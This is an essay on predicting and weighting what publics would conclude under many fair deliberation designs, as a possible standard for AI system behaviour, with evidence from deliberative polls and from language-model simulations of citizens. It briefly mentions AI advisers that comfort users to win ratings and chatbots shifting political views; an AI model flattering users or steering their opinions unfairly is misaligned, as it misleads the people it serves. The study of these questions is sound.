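# Combining predicted public verdicts across many defensible ways of deliberating

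## The proposal and its parts

Considered public judgment is what a public would conclude about a question after informed and fair deliberation, rather than what its members think now. The two can differ widely, since most people have never studied most of the questions pollsters ask them. One way to find the considered judgment is to stage a deliberation and see how views change, but there are many fair ways to stage one, and they sometimes lead to different conclusions. A possible response is to predict what the public would conclude under each of them, then average the predictions or take a vote among them. People who design AI systems have a particular interest in this method because they need some account of what the public would want those systems to do. A clear weakness is that someone has to decide how much each prediction counts, and that decision may be as arbitrary as choosing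 a single deliberation.

### The deliberative poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, came up with the deliberative poll in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have since run more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

Organisers poll a random, representative sample of the public on the issue. They send the participants balanced briefing materials, which they also publish, and invite them to one place for a weekend. The participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and prepare questions for competing experts and political leaders. At the end they answer the original poll questions again. Fishkin developed the method with Robert Luskin, a specialist in public opinion research. In *The Academic debate*, they call the reading, discussions and expert sessions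 the "deliberative treatment", much as a medical researcher would call the drug in a trial the treatment. The measured effect is the difference between the two polls.

In a well-known case, America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to a resort in Dallas in September 2019. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), the organisers drew a stratified random sample and randomly assigned its members to the event or a control group. Before the event, 37% of the delegates favoured cutting the number of refugees the United States resettles, and 40% opposed it. Afterwards, 61% opposed it. Bzdek (2026), in *Can deliberation save democracy?*, reports even larger swings within the parties. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 62% to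 21%.

Two details of the set-up affect how to read such numbers. By Participedia's account, the control group also received the briefing materials, so comparing the groups shows the effect of the discussions and expert panels but leaves out much of the effect of the reading. The organisers also chose their delegates from those willing to come among the 2,741 people in the event group who had filled in the first questionnaire. People willing to fly to Texas to discuss tax policy may deliberate differently from people who are not.

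The Stanford lab writes that the changes "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the opportunity to become more informed and more engaged. That wording assumes that people would reach the same conclusions through any fair procedure.

### Why aim an AI system at considered judgment

Suppose a company has to decide how its AI system should behave on a point where people disagree. An ordinary opinion poll would collect impressions formed from headlines, because one person's opinion on a public question changes almost nothing and so few people have a reason to study it. Social scientists call this rational ignorance. The problem is probably worse with AI, because many of the questions are so new that people have no settled view to report.

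The company could also skip the poll and learn from what its users seem to like. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that the values of good deliberation, such as mutual respect and reasoned justification, may conflict with people's "revealed preferences for validation and conflict avoidance", that is, with the preferences they show by their behaviour. Patients may give the highest ratings to a health adviser that comforts them. The same patients, after a weekend with doctors and bereaved families, might decide that they want it to be blunt. (They might also decide the opposite. Nobody knows before they have deliberated, or before someone has made a decent forecast.)

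*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues the case in more detail. It proposes using the opinion changes that deliberative polls produce as a standard for separating good from bad chatbot influence on people's political views. People who disagree about which way opinion should move can still agree that the process was fair. Participants also learn about the topic, and if they change their minds, they do so mainly for reasons they endorse.

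To test the standard, Hewitt and his co-authors recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned them to discuss policy proposals, 65 in all, with one of six language models. They compared the resulting shifts in opinion with those in four Stanford polls on the same proposals. On average, opinions shifted in similar directions after the chatbot conversations and in the polls. A control group that chatted with the models about travel showed no such pattern. The spread of opinion shrank in the polls but grew a little after the chatbot conversations, although the growth was not clearly larger than in the control group. The researchers say developers should not train models to match the poll results, because a model might produce the same shifts in a quite different way, and some kinds of influence might be better than a deliberative poll. Their work therefore supports using considered judgment to check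 AI systems more than to instruct them.

Other proposals are more ambitious. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: an extremely advanced AI should do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and knew themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, hold that the most powerful systems must act to align the future with "the will of humanity", and that technology for collective deliberation can help. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, hopes that Claude will follow a true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it wants Claude to be good by the standards of a "basin of consensus" that would emerge if humanity's moral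 traditions grew in ways people endorse. Yudkowsky and Anthropic both appeal to what people would conclude in better conditions than today's. Considered public judgment does the same much more modestly, since its better conditions are a few days of reading and discussion, and anyone who doubts a prediction can test it by holding the event.

None of this shows that people would be better off if AI systems followed their considered judgment. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that anyone who defends democratic approaches on that ground still has to argue for it, either as a general tendency or case by case. Anyone who claims that the public gets moral questions right more often than normative experts also presupposes that those questions have right answers. A defender can avoid this burden by appealing to fairness instead, arguing that the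 verdict deserves respect solely because of how people reached it. But that argument is harder to sustain if several equally fair procedures lead to different verdicts.

### One design among several

A deliberative design fully specifies how people deliberate: who takes part, what information they get, how the organisers group and moderate them, how long they talk and how they conclude. Even polls from the same laboratory differ on these points. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2019 delegates met in person at a hotel. In November 2025 the lab ran a forum with six technology companies on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from the lab, reports that the forum's 503 participants from the United States and India met on an AI-assisted online platform.

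Engaged California, a state programme for online deliberation, departs further from the model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), more than 900 people affected by the 2025 wildfires wrote over 1,300 comments, weighed 19 policy options and delivered a consensus action plan to state and local government. For its next topic, the economic effects of AI, the programme planned a survey open to all Californians, followed by video dialogues among a random and representative group. A deliberation can reasonably end with a consensus plan that participants agree on together, or with confidential questionnaires, as in a deliberative poll, which require no agreement.

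A design is defensible if it meets the accepted standards of fair deliberation and there is no agreed reason to rank it below its rivals. Participedia's "good conditions" for a deliberative poll include balanced materials and panels of diverse experts, so a booklet written by one side's lobbyists fails. But many designs pass, because two honest editors with the same brief would write different booklets. Somebody must still choose what goes into the booklet, and Hewitt and his co-authors concede that no one can make that choice from a "view from nowhere".

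There is evidence that the design of a deliberation can change its verdict, so an organiser can't assume that picking a defensible design at random is harmless. When the design does change the verdict, whoever picks the design also picks the answer, perhaps without knowing it. If no agreed reason favours that design over its rivals, the choice is arbitrary, and so is the answer to the extent that it depends on the choice.

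The simplest remedy would be to run every design and compare the results, but this quickly gets expensive. Ten features with two options each give 2^10 = 1,024 designs, and each design needs its own few hundred participants. This is why there is interest in forecasting the results, for instance with language models that simulate the participants.

### The formula

A predicted verdict is a forecast of what a public would conclude under one design. It can take the form of a support share, a plain yes or no, or a ranking of options. The ensemble is the set of defensible designs whose predicted verdicts someone wants to combine. Write D for the ensemble and v(d) for the predicted verdict under design d, here the percentage of participants who would end up answering yes. Each design also gets a weight w(d), which fixes how much its verdict counts. Weights are never negative and they add up to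 one. A complete assignment of weights to the designs is a weighting, or measure. The proposal is then:

combined support = Σ w(d) × v(d), summed over all designs d in D

If two designs have predicted support of 40% and 60%, and weights of 0.25 and 0.75 respectively, combined support is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 55%. With the weights swapped, it is 45%. A company that wants a majority before it lets its system do something would therefore allow it under the first weighting but not the second.

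Anyone who uses the formula has to defend five choices. The first is the set of designs, D, which requires a rule for what belongs in it and for when two entries differ only cosmetically and count as one design. The second is the predictions, which must be good enough to stand in for events that mostly will never take place. The third is the combination rule. The formula takes a weighted mean, but a median or a majority vote among the designs would use the same inputs and could give a different answer, and rankings need a rule of their own. The fourth is the target, meaning what the combined figure stands for in the world or in morality. The target is not obvious, because no public ever deliberates under an average of two designs. The fifth is the weights, and even equal weights need defending because they are one weighting among infinitely many.

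### An invented example

I will use one example throughout, and its question, designs and numbers are all made up. An AI health adviser talks with patients about their test results, some of which point to a poor prognosis. May the adviser hold the prognosis back until the patient asks? Answering no means that the adviser must raise it first.

The subject, at least, is close to what real publics have discussed. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* polled 202 participants across the United States on topics including rules for AI in health care, with 273 more people as a control group. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in the November forum were cautious about AI agents in complex, high-risk medical tasks, but more open to them with safeguards such as requiring the user's final approval.

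The eight designs in the example come from three choices with two options each.

- Information: participants read a balanced booklet, or they attend hearings where they question experts. (A Stanford poll would do both. Treating them as alternatives keeps the example small.)
- Grouping: organisers mix people with different starting views in each small group, or they put like-minded people together, which gives those who hold an unpopular view room to work out their case.
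- Closing: participants vote by secret ballot, or each group writes a joint statement and its members decide whether to sign.

Everything else, including the sampling and the length of the event, is the same in all eight designs. All eight are assumed to be defensible. The table gives the predicted percentage of participants who end by voting yes or signing a statement in favour.

| Information | Mixed groups, secret ballot | Mixed groups, joint statement | Like-minded groups, secret ballot | Like-minded groups, joint statement |
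|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet | 54 | 58 | 52 | 56 |
| Expert hearings | 44 | 51 | 30 | 35 |

The effect of grouping depends on how people were informed, so the table cannot be worked out by adding a single "hearings effect" to a single "grouping effect". Among people who have read the booklet, like-minded groups come out two points lower than mixed ones. After hearings, they come out 14 points lower with a secret ballot and 16 points lower with a joint statement. A joint statement always produces more yes answers than a secret ballot, by four to seven points.

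If the company behind the adviser paid for only one deliberation, with a booklet, mixed groups and a secret ballot, it would expect 54% support and could let the adviser wait. If it replaced the booklet with hearings and changed nothing else, it would expect 44% and would have to make the adviser speak up. By assumption, the company has no agreed reason to prefer either design.

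## Which designs enter the set

The eight designs in the invented example belong to the ensemble by assumption. Anyone building a real ensemble would have to decide which designs are fair enough to include. Accepted standards of fair deliberation settle some features of a design but not others. The unsettled features are a problem only if varying them changes what people conclude.

### What the standards settle

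Participants should resemble the public. Organisers usually invite a large random sample of residents, pool everyone who accepts, and draw the panel at random from that pool, subject to demographic quotas (*The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026). They must still choose which traits get a quota, and quotas for age and sex don't correct for people declining because the topic bores them. In 2009 the organisers of Europolis, a deliberative poll on immigration and climate change, invited 600 people from across the European Union to a hotel near Brussels, and 348 came. The doubt about the Dallas volunteers applies here too. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) concedes that nobody can know whether people who come are easier to sway than people who stay at home.

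The information given to participants should be accurate and balanced. One way to achieve this is to have opponents write it together. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) reports that AmericaSpeaks worked with more than thirty national organisations, both liberal and conservative, to prepare the reading material for its day of town halls on the US budget in 2010. Even with balanced information, organisers still have to choose how much space each argument gets and when participants meet the experts. At Europolis, participants talked in small groups before questioning the experts, but another organiser could reasonably reverse the order.

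Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, regard random assignment to groups as the ideal, because each small group is then a miniature sample of the public and hears a wide range of arguments. It is less clear that fairness requires random assignment, since there is also a case for like-minded groups. Group size also varies a lot. Europolis had groups of around 25, while Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe online rooms of 5 to 12.

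Moderators should be neutral, and deliberative polls train them not to voice opinions (*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, 2026). A neutral moderator can still steer the discussion firmly or hardly at all, and need not be human. On the Stanford platform that Goyal and his co-authors studied, software runs the speaking queue and gives each speaker up to 45 seconds.

There is little guidance on how long a deliberation should last, beyond a minimum. Claudia Chwalisz writes that when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collected examples of public deliberation, it required at least one full day of face-to-face meetings. None of the experiments described below varied the length.

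Experts disagree about how deliberation should end. In Chwalisz's definition, participants look for common ground to reach a group decision. Luskin and his co-authors hold that deliberation requires neither a search for consensus nor a collective decision, and they suspect that such tasks push people into agreeing. In Oregon, small panels of citizens study a ballot measure and write a statement about it for other voters. The statement need not include a support share, and without one a forecaster would have no value to enter for v(d) in the formula.

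### Moderators who take sides

The clearest evidence that a feature can matter comes from an experiment in an undergraduate course at Yale, reported in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013). In the autumn of 2007, 107 students voted on their own writing and exam requirements, and the result bound the whole class. They didn't know they were in an experiment. They met in 24 groups of four to six, discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam. Each group's moderator, a graduate student, read out three statements from a randomly assigned script that was either neutral or argued for one of the two options. Moderators with a partisan script could also nod or shake their heads, but they could do nothing else.

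In the groups with neutral moderators, 83% voted for three short papers and 17% for one short paper and one long one. Where the moderator argued for the long paper, support for it was 20.5 percentage points higher. Where the moderator argued for the short papers, their support was 14 points higher, although that estimate was much less certain, since few students were left to win over. In an earlier paper, Spada and Vreeland (2010), in *Participatory Decision Making*, pooled the two discussions and counted how many students switched:

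| Moderator | Students who changed their preference |
|---|---|
| Argued for a change | 25 of 66 |
| Neutral | 15 of 90 |
| Argued against a change | 0 of 58 |

These were short discussions among young people on a question with a lopsided majority, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to a weekend deliberation on health policy. Still, the moderators had no power over the students' grades and complained that the script paralysed them. Spada and Vreeland also report a study of a national deliberation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the moderators were officials and civil society leaders. Differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

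A moderator who takes sides fails the standard of neutrality, so these results mostly confirm that such designs should stay out of the ensemble. In the Yale experiment, Spada and Vreeland also randomly assigned some groups a strict speaking rule, under which people spoke for one minute at a time and nobody spoke twice until everyone had had a chance to speak once. In the first discussion, the rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator did. In the second, it made no significant difference, perhaps because there were hardly any dissenters for it to protect. A strict rule and a free conversation both look fair, so if this result is real, organisers who choose between them could be choosing the verdict. I would not put much weight on one quarter-hour discussion in one classroom, but an ensemble is meant to deal with this kind of effect.

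### Who sits in the group

Other experiments found much smaller effects. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, summarises three of them in *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*. In the United States in 2004 and 2005, researchers randomly assigned 3,128 people to 330 groups, surveyed them before and after they talked about politics, and checked whether people drifted towards the opinion of their group. Opinions moved that way on 4 of 34 questions. In two of the experiments, the researchers varied the size of the groups, whether members shared their individual opinions, and whether moderators were active or passive. None of these changes affected opinions. College graduates were heavily overrepresented, so the finding may hold best for educated participants.

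Luskin and his co-authors looked for three kinds of distortion in 21 deliberative polls. Homogenisation means a group's members become more alike. Polarisation means the group's average moves towards whichever extreme was nearer at the start. Domination means the average moves towards the starting views of the advantaged members, here men, the better educated and the better off. They had 2,601 cases, from 372 groups with several issues each, and placed every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1.

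The spread of opinion within a group shrank by 0.013 on average. Groups moderated slightly, moving 0.022 away from the nearer extreme. Domination ranged from −0.015 to 0.008, depending on the kind of advantage. Individual participants still changed their attitudes, by an average of 0.203 in one direction or the other.

That is reassuring about deliberative polls but weaker evidence about other designs. Luskin and his co-authors credit the result partly to features that many other designs lack: nobody asks participants to agree on anything, organisers discourage them from declaring a final position in front of the group, and they sit in randomly assigned groups. They add that systematic evidence on the effects of single features is scarce. The main exception they name is a 2012 experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker. As Spada and Vreeland summarise it, women had much less of a voice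 than men unless the group had many women, or had few but had to decide unanimously. This suggests that a closing rule can change who gets heard, but it leaves open whether the rule also changes the verdict.

The results from the budget town halls conflict with those from the J-PAL experiments. AmericaSpeaks seated participants at random, and Esterling and his co-authors analysed surveys from 2,793 of them at 339 tables in 19 cities. People at more conservative tables moved in a conservative direction, and those at more liberal tables moved in a liberal one. Conservatives at conservative tables did not become especially more conservative, nor did liberals at liberal tables become especially more liberal, so the discussions persuaded people without polarising them. The same pattern appeared in data from a 2007 event on health care in California.

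Noise may partly explain why Esterling and his co-authors found an effect of group composition when the earlier team found almost none. Survey answers vary even when opinions don't, and Esterling's team used a model designed to separate this variation from real change. When they applied the earlier team's simpler method to their own data, the effect was statistically significant on only two of six questions, and on none after they corrected for testing six at once. So the earlier finding of "no effect" on 30 of 34 questions may mean that the effect was too small for the method to detect.

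But even a real effect of this kind need not change the verdict. Suppose everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the average opinion of their tablemates. Reseating the room changes who influences whom, but each person's opinion still has the same total weight in the averages that others respond to, so the average opinion in the room is the same under every seating plan. Only the spread changes, which can still move the share of yes votes if many people are close to switching between yes and no. Grouping can have a larger effect only under further conditions, such as one side being easier to sway than the other, or like-minded groups coming up with arguments that mixed groups miss. The 14-point gap after expert hearings in the invented example depends on an assumption of this sort.

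It is unclear from the wider literature how often deliberation increases polarisation. Goyal and his co-authors cite a review of eighty papers on the subject, in which about half reported an increase and half a decrease.

### Which features the ensemble needs

If a feature has no effect on the verdict, the weights on its options don't matter, because every split gives the same combined figure. If the effect is small, the weights can change the combined figure only slightly. In the invented example, moving all the weight from secret ballots to joint statements, with the other proportions unchanged, can raise combined support by at most seven points. If that limit were half a point, the company could drop the choice of closing from the ensemble and halve the number of designs.

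If a feature has an effect, the ensemble has to include more than one of its defensible options. Including only one would by default make a choice that the method was supposed to avoid.

It is hard to know which features are harmless, because a feature can have no effect in one setting and a large effect in another. In the example, a company that tested grouping only with booklets would have dropped it and missed its large effect after hearings. Researchers also don't always know why a deliberation changes minds. Compared with a control group of 729 people, the Europolis participants became more liberal on immigration, greener and more pro-European. Sanders tested five explanations, including the kind of people who came, what they learned and pressure to conform in the small groups, and found none of them satisfactory. Until someone has measured a feature's effect reasonably well in more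 than one setting, the cautious choice is to keep its options in the set.

### Leaving a design out gives it a weight of zero

Choosing which designs enter the set also decides part of the weighting. Leaving a design out has the same effect on the combined verdict as including it with a weight of zero.

The table shows how much the choice of designs can affect the result in the invented example. Every included design has the same weight, so the results differ only because of which designs were included.

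| Designs admitted | Combined support for letting the adviser wait |
|---|---|
| All eight | 47.5% |
| Mixed groups only | 51.75% |
| Mixed groups with a secret ballot | 49% |
| Mixed groups with a joint statement | 54.5% |

A company that followed Luskin and his co-authors would admit mixed groups with a secret ballot and find a narrow majority against letting the adviser wait. If it kept the mixed groups but followed Chwalisz's definition and asked for a group decision, it would find a clear majority in favour. Both lists come from experts on deliberation, and in either case the company could truthfully say that it had weighted all admissible designs equally.

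Some exclusions are still justified. There is an agreed reason to exclude a design whose moderator campaigns for one side, so it should get a weight of zero. Exclusion risks being arbitrary when some competent people would admit a design and others wouldn't.

### Three rules for admission

**A list of minimum standards** would admit any design that meets them, including designs nobody has tried, which suits a method built on forecasts. But the rule assumes that people agree on the standards and on where to set each threshold, and for collective decisions they plainly don't. A list also turns differences of degree into pass or fail, whereas Luskin and his co-authors think of deliberation as the high end of a continuum. If the minimum were one day, an event that lasted the full day would get full weight, and one that ended an hour early would get none.

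Lists also reflect the purposes of the people who made them. For its collection of cases, the OECD required face-to-face meetings and a process initiated by a public authority. Those criteria suit an organisation that advises governments, but using them to test fairness would exclude the forums that Stanford ran with Meta, because they met online and no public authority initiated them.

Luskin and his co-authors suggest judging designs by their results instead, since a design that produces a lot of homogenisation, polarisation or domination is probably not very deliberative. Admitting designs according to the opinions they produce involves only limited circularity, because the test ignores which side gains, and organisers can run it on questions other than the one they want to decide. The test does need many questions, because a good design can look bad on a single one. The researchers acknowledge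 that ignorance and inattention sometimes keep opinions artificially close to the middle, in which case good deliberation would move people away from it.

**Designs in use.** The company could admit whatever designs organisers actually use. This rule would exclude fanciful designs and make forecasts easier to check against real events. It would still allow plenty of variety, since *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that citizens' assemblies, citizens' panels and deliberative polls differ in the questions they suit, their size and their duration. But the rule assumes that organisers choose designs because they are fair, when they may choose them because they are cheap or familiar. Some practices are also unfair. One of the two Yale researchers sat in on the weekly meetings of a participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt, shout at and threaten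 participants. The company would therefore need minimum standards as well. Such standards also depend to some extent on existing practice. Chwalisz explains in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* that the OECD derived its principles from data on existing processes, with the help of experienced practitioners, and a list made that way will tend to favour what people already do.

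**Designs that critics on each side accept.** The company would ask people who disagree about the question itself to review the designs, and would admit only those that neither side rejects. Such designs are hard to dismiss as rigged. For the health adviser, the reviewers might be a patients' group that wants full disclosure and a group of palliative care doctors who prefer to wait for the patient to ask. The budget town halls show that opponents can at least agree on a booklet.

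The rule assumes that someone can identify the sides. The town hall survey asked about ways to cut the deficit, so a participant who doubted that it needed cutting could find the booklet fair and still feel left out. The rule also assumes that critics judge the procedure rather than the result. If the patients' group has seen the table of predictions, it will reject booklets because they are predicted to produce a majority for waiting, whatever the grouping and closing. The doctors will reject three of the four kinds of hearing. These tactical rejections would leave only one design, hearings with mixed groups and a joint statement, at 51%.

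A sensible procedure would combine the rules. The company would start from a short list of minimum standards, ask critics on each side to amend it before anyone has seen a forecast, and use existing practice only to find designs the list might have missed. It should also publish the predicted verdicts for the designs that remain in dispute, so that readers can see whether the zeros decided the result.

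## Predicting the verdict of each design

Once the company has settled on its eight designs, it needs a predicted verdict for each. One way is to have language models play the citizens, which costs very little compared with hosting real citizens in a hotel for a weekend. But when researchers simulated a real deliberative poll with six models, all six put the majority on the wrong side, and averaging their results did not help.

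### How a simulation produces a verdict

For example, to predict the verdict of the design with a booklet, mixed groups and a secret ballot, the company writes several hundred short profiles of citizens, matching the public's mix of ages, regions and so on. Each profile goes into the instructions for one copy of a language model, called an agent. A program prompts every agent for its view, gives it the booklet and sorts the agents into small groups that each mix different starting views. In each round of discussion, every agent receives the transcript so far and adds a few sentences. At the end, the program prompts each agent privately for a yes or a no. The percentage of yes answers is v(d), the predicted verdict for that design.

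To predict the verdict of another design, the company changes one step. For hearings, it replaces the booklet with experts' answers to the agents' questions. For like-minded groups, it seats agents with others who share their starting view. For a joint statement, it has each group draft a text and asks each member whether to sign it. The method works only if these changes affect the agents roughly as they would affect people.

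### Leike's proposal

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed simulated deliberation in "A proposal for importing society's values", a March 2023 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He noted that a representative panel of real citizens costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while AI developers face millions of small questions about values, such as whether a chatbot gave a suitable answer about abortion.

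In Leike's method, developers collect such questions, pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with AI assistants, and record the discussions. They then train a language model on these records to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's upbringing, politics and moral convictions. When a new question comes up, copies of the model given different backgrounds deliberate on it, and a vote or a search for compromise produces an answer.

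He imagines a button in ChatGPT that lets a user object to a reply. Pressing it would start a simulated panel, and if the panel ruled against the reply, the case could go to human reviewers. People would still make the important decisions.

Leike also suggests letting users vary the protocol, the voting method and the membership to see how the result changes, which comes close to forecasting one verdict per design. His preferred measure of success is how often simulated panels reach the same decisions as real ones, but this is also the most expensive test because it requires holding real panels. He lists as one drawback that it is technically hard to make simulated participants learn about a topic and change their minds as people do.

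Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* objects that the method would bind AI systems to the opinions of a few ordinary people from a single year. It also asks whether companies would handpick the participants to get the results they want. Leike's plan partly addresses the first objection, since developers can repeat the recording and training as society's views change. The second is harder to answer, and an ensemble offers no protection, because a model trained on a handpicked group would bias the forecast for every design in the same direction.

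### Imitating a population

A simulated public should start out with roughly the opinions of the real one. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They took 640 fictional Koreans from a publicly available collection, each with a sex, age, education, region and short life story. Six language models played these personas and chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The real answers came from two national surveys.

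The personas' choices matched the survey poorly. Depending on the model, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the survey's by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. When GPT-6-sol, the main model, played the personas, 98% of them preferred looser income limits on housing loans to more reserved housing for young families, compared with 53% in the survey. Adding life stories to the demographic details did not help. GPT-6-sol missed by 31 points with the life stories, 30 with the demographic details alone and 41 with no persona.

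The personas were also too similar to each other. In one version, they received the original questionnaires and picked their top two options from a list. Two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents. GPT-6-sol personas also predicted the direction of differences between demographic groups no better than chance, matching the real direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversing it in 51.

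This would already be a problem for some designs. Organisers put old and young people in the same group partly because their views tend to differ. If the agents' views don't vary with age as people's do, the simulated group lacks the mix of views that the design is meant to provide.

### Debates and monologues

Jang and his co-authors next had the personas debate in groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds. The discussions looked good because the GPT-6-sol agents answered each other's points, nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and changed sides in 35 to 50% of cases.

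To test whether the discussion caused these changes, the team reran the rooms as monologues, in which each agent spoke as often as before but saw only its own earlier statements. For five of the six models, the average final split was within half an agent of the split after a debate. Hearing the other agents somewhat changed the outcomes of individual rooms, mostly on the one question that divided GPT-6-sol's personas fairly evenly, but most of that effect disappeared when averaged over many rooms.

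For GPT-6-sol, the starting split made little difference either. On six of seven questions, rooms that began unanimous on one side ended close to rooms that began unanimous on the other. Both ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey stage. On five of the seven questions, the real public's opinion lay outside the range of the rooms' final opinions. The most likely explanation is that the agents drift towards an answer the model already favours.

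This is a serious problem for an ensemble. In the invented example, four of the eight designs differ from the other four only in how organisers group people. If agents end up with the same opinions whoever is in their group, the simulation will predict nearly the same verdict for mixed and like-minded groups. The company might then conclude that grouping has little effect on the verdict and stop varying it in the ensemble. That conclusion could be right, since some experiments with human groups also found little effect of group composition, but the simulation would not be evidence for it.

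One line in the first-round prompt, telling an agent which side it had chosen in the survey, had a much larger effect on whether the agent changed sides than the other participants did. With that line included, the share of agents that changed sides over the debate fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% for the other models.

The quality of the discussion does not show which simulation to trust. Political scientists score real deliberations on how well speakers justify their claims, respect others and appeal to the common good. Jang and colleagues had two outside language models score GPT-6-sol's rooms on the same three measures. Monologues scored at least as high as debates on all three. Rooms in which no agent changed sides scored at least as high as ordinary ones, except on appeals to the common good.

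The scores are also unreliable. GPT-6-sol rated the justifications in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while the outside models gave them 1.95, and two human annotators agreed only weakly on every measure except respect. A company that chose its simulation by transcript quality could easily choose one in which nobody ever changes sides.

### The Shin-Kori test

In 2017 a South Korean deliberative poll asked whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, the share in favour of resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

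These percentages stayed steady even though most of the undecided panelists took a side. The undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3% of the whole panel, while support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The undecided must have split in much the same proportion as everyone else.

The organisers had released records from the first survey, so the Korean team could build agents from real respondents. They picked 498 records that matched the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age, and gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming among those who took a side. The last row is calculated from the six rows above it by simple arithmetic.

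| | Before information | After reading | After debate | After debate, respondent's first answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 52.8 |
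| Average of the six models | 54.8 | 45.5 | 41.5 | 51.0 |

After the debate, all six models had a majority for halting. Their average was only about 2 points from the truth before the agents received any information, but about 18 points off after the debate. The individual models hardly got worse, missing by an average of 17.0 points at the start and 17.7 at the end. Most of the error cancelled out at the start, when two models were too high and four too low, but none did at the end, when all six were too low.

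As the models' average got worse, the gap between their highest and lowest forecasts also shrank, from 60 points at the start to less than 19 at the end. Anyone who took agreement between models as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the final figures most. The average was good at the start and still got worse, so a simulated public's match with an ordinary opinion poll is weak evidence of how well it will deliberate.

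The last column comes from a version in which the first-round prompt told each agent which side its real respondent had taken in the first survey. Agents built from undecided respondents were not given a side. This change raised the average from 41.5% to 51.0%, and five of the six models now produced a majority for resuming. The forecasts were more accurate, but mainly because the agents copied the answer in the prompt. When that answer contradicted what agents had said after reading the summaries, 88 to 100% of them ended on the side in the prompt. Copying first-survey answers gives an accurate forecast on a question like this one, where the real split barely changed. It would have failed in Dallas, where opposition to cutting the number of refugees rose from 40% to 61%.

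A forecaster who assumed that the split would stay at 57.0% would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, a smaller error than that of any simulation in the table. One poll can't show that assuming no change is a good rule, but there is not yet a good reason to include a simulation in an ensemble if it does worse than that.

All six models gave the right outcome when asked about the poll directly, so they may have read about it. That knowledge should have made their predictions more accurate if it had any effect. When Jang and his co-authors replaced the names of the plant and nearby places with fictional or vague ones, no model's final figure came more than 2 points closer to the real one, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's figure fell from 45.0% to 18.7%.

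Another experiment may help explain why debates and monologues end so similarly. The team showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the stated source. When the argument was labeled as the agent's own from its last turn, 81 to 93% switched sides. When it was labeled as another participant's, 10 to 57% switched, and in every model this was fewer than when the argument had no label.

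### Limits and better results

The real panel spent three days with experts, moderators and question-and-answer sessions, while the simulated agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and exchanged a few sentences over three rounds. If questioning the experts kept the real panel steady, a simulation without it can't be expected to reproduce the result. Each agent also had only five facts about its respondent, and all the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The comparison covers a single poll. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether particular agents changed their minds as their respondents did.

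The test also differs from Leike's proposal because the Korean team gave instructions to ready-made models, whereas he wanted to train a model on recordings of people deliberating. Their results are evidence against instructing ready-made models, but they don't show how well a trained model would do.

Some evidence suggests that training helps. In a 2025 study, Jarrett and colleagues trained language agents to stand in for particular people in discussions that seek a consensus. According to *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), the study showed that current models can come close to the outcome those people would have reached themselves. Standing in for particular people is a different task from forecasting a whole public's verdict, but it is closer to what Leike had in mind.

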